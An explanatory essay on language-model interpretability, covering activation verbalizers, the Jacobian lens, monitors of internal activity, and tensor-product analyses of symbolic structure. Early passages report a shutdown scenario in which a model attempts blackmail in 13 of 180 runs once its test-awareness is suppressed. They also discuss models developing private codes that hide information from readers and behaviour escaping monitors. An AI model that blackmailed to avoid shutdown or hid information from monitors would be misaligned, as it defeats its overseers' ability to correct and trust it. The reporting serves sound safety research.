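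Another danger is that the two models might develop a private code, such as an order of paragraphs that carries information the reconstructor uses and no reader notices. The researchers tested for this by shuffling the points in a description, paraphrasing it or translating it into French. Each change lowered the quality of the reconstruction only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Removing contradictions and condensing the text lowered it more, but those changes also remove ordinary content. The tests therefore show little sign of a code so far, but the writing became steadily worse during training, and the researchers think that enough further training would probably produce a code.

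The verbalizer is also a full language model, so it can draw conclusions that are not in the activation vector. Nobody can trace a sentence back to a part of the vector. Some activity may also be impossible to describe in words. For example, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour might be unable to describe the trigger even when other methods can detect it.

The method also takes a lot of computation. At 500 tokens per vector, describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating 5 million tokens. The Jacobian lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer and can't produce a false quotation, but its output is a list of single words. The two methods are therefore more useful together, with the lens screening large amounts of activity and the autoencoder describing selected parts of it.

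### From research tool to monitor

These methods were part of the background to Anthropic's change of priorities in December 2026. Lindsey explained that it had proved difficult to account completely for a model's mechanisms, whereas translating its activity into text was proving tractable. Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this kind on models in use, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

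Such monitors are increasingly needed because models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written steps, and that OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows what monitoring a model's internal activity can add to reading its output. In a test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 reads that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and it often wrote that the situation was clearly a test. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the prompt. When the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, the share of runs in which the model mentioned a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and it attempted blackmail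 in 13 of 180 runs. In most of the other runs, it still refused on ethical grounds.

A warning sign in the J-space is useful, but the absence of one is weak evidence of safety. Gurnee and colleagues caution that training could make a harmful behaviour so automatic that it no longer passes through the J-space, just as the model breaks lines in the right place without any number appearing in the lens.

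## Recovering symbolic structure from vectors

A readout of "cats", "chase" and "dogs" doesn't show which animals are chasing which. The simplest form of the linear representation hypothesis has the same problem, because it only adds up concept vectors. Suppose the vector for "cats" is (2, 1) and the vector for "dogs" is (1, 3). Then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both become (3, 4) plus the vector for "chase", because the order of addition doesn't change the sum.

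Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. A system has to represent both which elements are present and which position each one occupies. McCoy and colleagues point out that the problem arises wherever people use symbols. For example, 4 − 7 is not the same as 7 − 4, and "if P, then Q" is not the same as "if Q, then P". Language models handle such differences well, so their activity must contain more than a set of concepts.

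### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, called this property systematicity and argued that neural networks, as models of the mind, gave no explanation of it. (Jerry Fodor is the philosopher who later attacked Churchland's state-space semantics.)

"Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture" (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) compares two machines that infer A from "A and B". The first is a classical symbolic machine, which writes "A&B" on a tape and follows the rule that whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears, it writes P. The same rule works for "C&D" because each expression literally contains its parts. The second machine is a network in which one node stands for "A and B" and excites another node that stands for A. The first node has no parts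 that stand for A and B, even though its label does. This design does not guarantee that a network that can infer A from "A and B" can also infer C from "C and D". Replacing the node with a pattern over many units does not help, since the pattern can still lack parts that stand for A and B.

Fodor and Pylyshyn also considered using features such as "John-agent" and "Mary-patient" as a repair. These work for one clause but can be ambiguous when there are two. The features for "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" are John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates and Sally-patient, which fit "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" equally well. More specific features, such as "agent of a loving of Mary", would remove the ambiguity, but a network would then need roughly as many features as a language has sentences.

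They allowed that networks might show how a brain implements a symbol system. But the explanation would then come from the symbols, and the network would be an implementation detail.

### Binding by multiplication

Smolensky thought that a network that merely ran a symbolic program would be faster and would tolerate hardware faults, but would be just as brittle as the program. He wanted instead to put symbolic structures into a network's activity and let the network process them in its own way. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) describes how to do this. He says the work began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

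A tensor product representation divides a structure into fillers, which are its elements, and roles, which are their positions. Fillers and roles each have a vector. Let the role "subject" be (0.6, 0.8) and the role "object" be (0.8, −0.6). Binding a filler to a role means multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other:

- cats ⊗ subject = [[1.2, 1.6], [0.6, 0.8]]
- dogs ⊗ object = [[0.8, −0.6], [2.4, −1.8]]

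The code for the sentence is the sum of the two, [[2.0, 1.0], [3.0, −1.0]]. "Dogs chase cats" gives [[2.2, −0.4], [2.6, 1.8]], so the two sentences no longer share a code.

To find the subject of the first sentence, multiply its code by the subject's role vector. The first row gives 2.0 × 0.6 + 1.0 × 0.8 = 2, and the second gives 3.0 × 0.6 − 1.0 × 0.8 = 1. The result is (2, 1), the vector for "cats". Multiplying by the object's role vector gives (1, 3), which is "dogs". This works because, for fillers f₁ and f₂ in roles r₁ and r₂,

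(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂) r₁ = f₁(r₁ · r₁) + f₂(r₂ · r₁)

The role vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular, so the first dot product is 1 and the second is 0.

If the role vectors aren't orthogonal, the calculation returns a mixture of the fillers. For example, if the object's role is (1, 0), its dot product with the subject's role is 0.6, and the same calculation returns cats + 0.6 × dogs, or (2.6, 2.8). Smolensky proved that exact recovery is still possible as long as the role vectors are linearly independent. It requires a different multiplier, here (0, 1.25), whose dot product is 1 with the subject's role and 0 with the object's. Only two role vectors can be linearly independent in a plane, so adding a role for the verb would require a third dimension.

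The method needs far fewer vectors than a separate feature for each word in each role. For 1,000 words and 20 roles, it takes 1,020 vectors instead of 20,000. It does not automatically solve the problem of John, Mary, Bill and Sally, because two clauses that share the same roles still add up to an ambiguous code. Smolensky described the same ambiguity for pairs of letters. More specific roles, such as "subject of the first clause", can resolve it, and his method can build these by binding one role to another.

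Researchers disagreed about whether this met the challenge. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted symbols that literally contain their parts, but the four numbers for "cats chase dogs" include no separate copy of "cats". *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) said it was generally unclear whether the proposed models, including Smolensky's, explained systematicity without merely implementing a classical system. Smolensky had also designed his representation by hand. In 1990 he doubted that the learning methods of the time could produce anything like it for language, but added that if networks ever did learn such representations, someone would still have to explain how they worked.

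### Rules extracted from trained networks

Other researchers in the 1990s tried to convert trained networks into if-then rules or decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of questions. Some methods searched for the combinations of inputs that turn each unit on. With on-off inputs, the number of combinations doubles with each added input, so an exhaustive search is practical only for units with few inputs.

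TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published in 1996, builds a decision tree from a network's inputs and outputs without examining its units. It uses the network to label examples, and generates new ones when too few real examples reach a branch. A branch can depend on, for example, whether at least two of three conditions are true. The main measure of success is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the tree and the network agree.

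The first tomato network shows why making a rule easier to read can lower its fidelity. The table gives three rules for "ripe" and their fidelity if redness and softness are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Rule for "ripe" | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| Redness above 0.6 | 81% |
| Redness above 0.47 and softness below 0.67 | 88% |
| Redness above 1/3 and softness below 1.25 × redness − 0.25 | 100% |

The middle rule classifies all four of the original tomatoes correctly, but it also accepts a tomato with redness 0.5 and softness 0.6, for which the network's output is only 0.1. A tree that tests one measurement at a time can follow the network's slanted boundary only in steps, so it needs more tests to match the network more closely. The exact rule is short, but its second condition is no closer to a familiar concept than unit 2 was. If the network's inputs were pixels, even the individual tests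 would mean little to a reader.

Perfect fidelity would not show what happens inside the network either, because the three driving networks would all produce the same rules for when to stop, even though their symbols had different meanings.

### Fitting a formula to a network that reverses lists

In August 2026, McCoy and colleagues, who include Smolensky, reported a search for symbolic structure in the activity itself. Their method, DISCOVER, tests whether a network that nobody designed to use tensor products has activity that fits the formula

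E′ = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

The matrix W and the vector b can rotate, stretch, shift and resize the code, so a match does not depend on how the network's axes are oriented.

Their running example is a recurrent network, a type that reads its input one item at a time. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the network to reverse lists of up to six letters, so that "Q M Z" becomes "Z M Q". One half, the encoder, compresses the list into a vector E of 64 numbers. The other half, the decoder, writes the reversed list from E.
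2. Choose a scheme that gives each letter a role.
3. Adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until E′ is as close to E as possible.
4. Give the decoder E′ instead of E, and count how often it gets the whole list right.

The researchers trained ten such networks, all of which reversed every list in a test set correctly. They tried five role schemes on each.

| Scheme | Role of M in "Q M Z C" | Result |
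|---|---|---|
| Position from the left | Second | Poor |
| Position from the right | Third from last | Almost as good as both positions |
| Both positions | Second and third from last | At least 99.98% in every network |
| Neighbouring letters | Between Q and Z | Worse than both positions |
| No positions | Present | Poor |

The pattern makes sense because position from the right matters most for reversing a list. No scheme was guaranteed to succeed, since each implies equations that an ordinary network need not satisfy. Under the first scheme, for example, the vector for "Q M Z" minus the one for "Q S" plus the one for "V S" has to equal the vector for "V M Z", because all the other pairs cancel. Extra adjustable numbers do not explain the result either, since the most successful scheme has 21 roles and the neighbour scheme has 729.

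McCoy and colleagues repeated the test with three other kinds of network and two other tasks, copying a list and interleaving letters from its two ends. Using both positions gave an average accuracy of 97.3 per cent in the worst of the 12 combinations and more than 99 per cent in the rest. When networks had to put the letters into alphabetical order, which makes the original order irrelevant, the scheme with no positions worked fairly well. Networks seem to encode order mainly when the task depends on it, although most of the alphabetising networks still retained some information about it.

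### Seven language models and one set of new readers

A transformer has no single vector for a sentence. McCoy and colleagues guessed that the vector at the closing period would serve as one, since the period is the first position where the model can use the whole sentence. They studied Gemma 3 27B, GPT-2 XL, GPT-OSS 20B, Pythia 12B, Qwen3 14B, OLMo 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each model, they trained a new network to reconstruct the text from the period's vector, then gave that network the formula's vector instead.

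Reconstruction of short sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" was perfect from both the real vectors and the formula's. The formula's vectors worked about as well as the real ones for lists of three to five nouns, and better for longer and more varied sentences. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the new network reproduced 71 per cent of sentences exactly from the real vectors and 96 per cent from the formula's.

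McCoy and colleagues conclude that the models' vectors have this structure in a noisy form, which the formula cleans up. That is plausible, but the formula starts from the sentence's words and their positions, so it can restore details that the model's own vector has lost. The higher score suggests that the new network relies on the structure, but the period's own record of the sentence is less complete than 96 per cent implies.

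Word order also gave a better fit than grammatical position, even when the researchers trained the new network to write out a grammatical analysis. Because they had trained that network themselves, its success did not show that the language models use the structure.

### Replacing a model's activity in four domains

To find out, they let a language model do its own reading. They gave GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, six tasks from four domains:

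- **Arithmetic:** calculating expressions such as 7 + −6 × 3.
- **Logic:** choosing the conclusion that follows from two premises, such as "No polite agents are painters" and "All gamblers are painters".
- **Code:** predicting what a short Python function does to a list of letters.
- **Language:** making a sentence passive, changing it to the present tense, or turning it into a question.

They left the instructions and worked examples unchanged. For the part of the prompt that varied, they replaced every vector at all 25 layers with the formula's version, then let the model write its answer.

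The most successful scheme assumes that each token's vector encodes that token and all the earlier ones. Each role combines the earlier token's position with the current token's position. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector for "poet" therefore contains "spy" in a role that might be called "subject noun, relative to the object noun". Schemes in which each vector encodes only its own token did worse.

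With its own activity, GPT-OSS answered 76 per cent of the logic problems correctly, 94 per cent of the passives and more than 96 per cent of the rest. Accuracy was nearly the same with the formula's vectors, and the largest gap was 2.36 per cent, in arithmetic.

These figures measure how often the answers are correct, not how often they match what the model would otherwise have written. Two versions that each solve 76 per cent of the logic problems could in principle give different answers to as many as 48 per cent of them. The comparison is more informative for tasks that GPT-OSS hardly ever gets wrong.

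### Moving a word to another role

Because the formula is a sum, an investigator can take out one pair and put in another. To move "clever" from the object to the subject of "The spy helped the clever poet", the edit is

new activity = old activity − W(clever ⊗ object adjective) + W(clever ⊗ subject adjective)

The researchers edited every vector that should contain "clever" according to the role scheme. The edit starts from the model's own activity, so whatever the formula failed to capture stays in place. GPT-OSS should then behave as if it had read "The clever spy helped the poet".

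The experiment covered 31 types of edit, with 100 examples of each, and the model gave the intended answer 90.3 per cent of the time on average.

| Edit | Success |
|---|---|
| Replace a number in an arithmetic expression | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers in an expression | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 89.2% |
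| Move a relative clause from object to subject | 95.8% |

The last three come from the present-tense task, where moving a relative clause can also require a verb to change from singular to plural, and the model made that change. These edits are the best answer so far to the objection that a tensor product does not really contain its parts, because changing one part has the effect the symbolic description predicts.

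Editing only the vector at the word itself worked almost as well as editing more vectors when replacing a word, but much less well when moving one. GPT-OSS apparently stores a word's identity mostly in that word's vector and spreads its position in the structure over many vectors.

The word-order scheme had done nearly as well as the grammatical one on the language tasks, so the edits might only have been changing a word's place in line. McCoy and colleagues tested this with pairs of sentences such as these:

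- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

In both sentences, moving "popular" to "librarian" takes it from fifth place to eighth, but the grammatical change differs because "librarian" is the object of the first sentence and part of a prepositional phrase in the second. If only word order mattered, an edit made for one sentence would work in the other. For this type of pair, edits always worked in the sentence they were made for and never worked when swapped. With relative clauses the difference was smaller, and in one condition the swapped edits succeeded 39 and 61 per cent of the time. The model's representation of structure seems to combine grammar and word order, in proportions that vary with the construction.

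### Pairings that the formula had not seen

A formula with enough dimensions could fit well even if the network used a lookup table, with an unrelated vector for every pair, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object", because the formula could learn each vector separately. McCoy and colleagues therefore withheld some pairs while they fitted the formula. For example, they fitted it on lists that never had C in third position, then tested it on lists that did.

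The formula can predict the missing vector only if the network combines letters and positions in a regular way. Otherwise it could at best place the familiar letters correctly and assign the others at random. With n unseen pairs, a random assignment is right one time in n!, or one time in six when n is 3. To check this, the researchers built one network with true tensor products and another with a random vector for each pair. The formula fitted both networks on familiar pairs, but on unseen pairs it worked only for the network with tensor products.

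It also did better than guessing for nearly all the trained networks. Arithmetic was the clearest exception among the GPT-OSS tasks. In a preliminary test on expressions with two unseen pairs, the best version got 43 per cent right, while guessing would get 50 per cent. GPT-OSS may store numbers and their positions in a less regular way than it stores words.

These results depended on a penalty that discourages the formula from using more dimensions than it needs. In the preliminary test, the penalty raised accuracy on unseen pairs from 0 to between 86 and 90 per cent for the periods in three language models. The penalty does not create regularity in the model, but without it the formula tends to memorise pairs, and an investigator could easily miss existing structure.

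### What a good fit leaves open

DISCOVER requires the investigator to supply the roles. It can show that a role scheme is bad, as it did with position from the left in the reversing network, but it cannot identify a better one. An earlier version by Soulos and colleagues learned its own roles. McCoy and colleagues did not use it because they wanted to study how networks encode structure without also having to discover which structure to look for. They based their role schemes for GPT-OSS on their own knowledge of arithmetic, logic, Python and grammar, and the scheme for code has 3,771 roles.

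A successful scheme may also include more information than the network's own. A network that encoded only positions from the left would fit perfectly under the scheme with both positions, because the formula could leave the extra information unused. Almost every well-known method of coding structures in vectors is a special case of the formula, so a good fit does not identify which one a network uses. It also does not explain how the network builds its vectors, because the components of a transformer do not normally calculate tensor products.

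The tasks were also favourable to finding symbolic structure. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that a simple symbolic program could do all of them perfectly, and that this is not true of most natural uses of language. A sentence in a novel has structure, but it also has tone, hints and half-relevant associations, and nobody has a list of roles for those.

The activity that the formula leaves out might matter in such cases. A formula for the two-unit tomato layer could drop softness and still reproduce every output, but it would fail if the layer fed a part that needed softness. Likewise, a formula that preserves GPT-OSS's ability to make sentences passive may have dropped what the model would use to continue the story. Running the same replacement on ordinary text would show how much is missing, but that requires role schemes for it.

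### Do networks implement symbols?

McCoy and colleagues place their results between two older positions. Eliminativists hold that successful networks make symbols unnecessary in theories of thought. Implementationalists, such as Fodor and Pylyshyn, hold that a network can behave like a symbol system only by implementing one. The middle position, which McCoy and colleagues call limitivism and trace to Smolensky's work on the subsymbolic level, is that networks approach symbol systems without matching them exactly.

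The imperfect scores are part of their evidence, since a true symbol system would have responded correctly to every edit. But an edit can also fail because the investigator chose slightly wrong roles or fitted the vectors imprecisely. So the average of 90.3 per cent, which one would expect from approximate symbols, might also come from exact symbols measured imprecisely.

Networks' errors on new combinations are better evidence against full implementation. McCoy and colleagues cite work by Kim and Linzen on networks whose training data included the word "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence. The networks often made mistakes when it appeared as the object, a kind of failure that systematicity rules out. The tests with withheld pairs do not contradict this, because the researchers withheld those pairs only from the formula, not from the networks. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network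 may develop regular codes only for combinations that appeared in its training data.

A year earlier, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, had approached the dispute from human psychology. They examined three abilities long taken as signs of symbols in the mind: combining known elements in new ways, producing an endless variety of sentences, and learning from few examples. Networks now show all three to a considerable degree. About 67 per cent of the sentences that GPT-2 writes, for instance, have a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shares. Networks can also generalise from a few examples if they are first trained on many small learning problems. Some networks trained this way match people's answers, including their departures from strict rules, better than purely symbolic models do.

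Griffiths and colleagues conclude that these abilities are no longer evidence that people think using symbols. Following the neuroscientist David Marr, they separate the problem a system solves from the steps it takes to solve it. They argue that symbols remain useful for describing the problem, partly because the networks learned from language, code and mathematics, which are themselves symbolic systems. The comparison with people is limited, since a person learns a language from perhaps 10 to 100 million words and a large model from trillions.

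This argument holds only if the networks lack symbolic structure, because otherwise they are not a counterexample to the old inference from systematic behaviour to symbols. R. Thomas McCoy co-wrote both papers. The earlier one lists the direct implementation of symbols among the possible findings of research on networks' internal workings, and predicts that the truth lies somewhere between that and the absence of symbols. The DISCOVER results suggest that, on tasks with a clear symbolic description, networks are closer to implementing symbols directly than one would expect from their architecture. These results provide no direct evidence about human minds, because nobody has yet fitted the formula to brain recordings.
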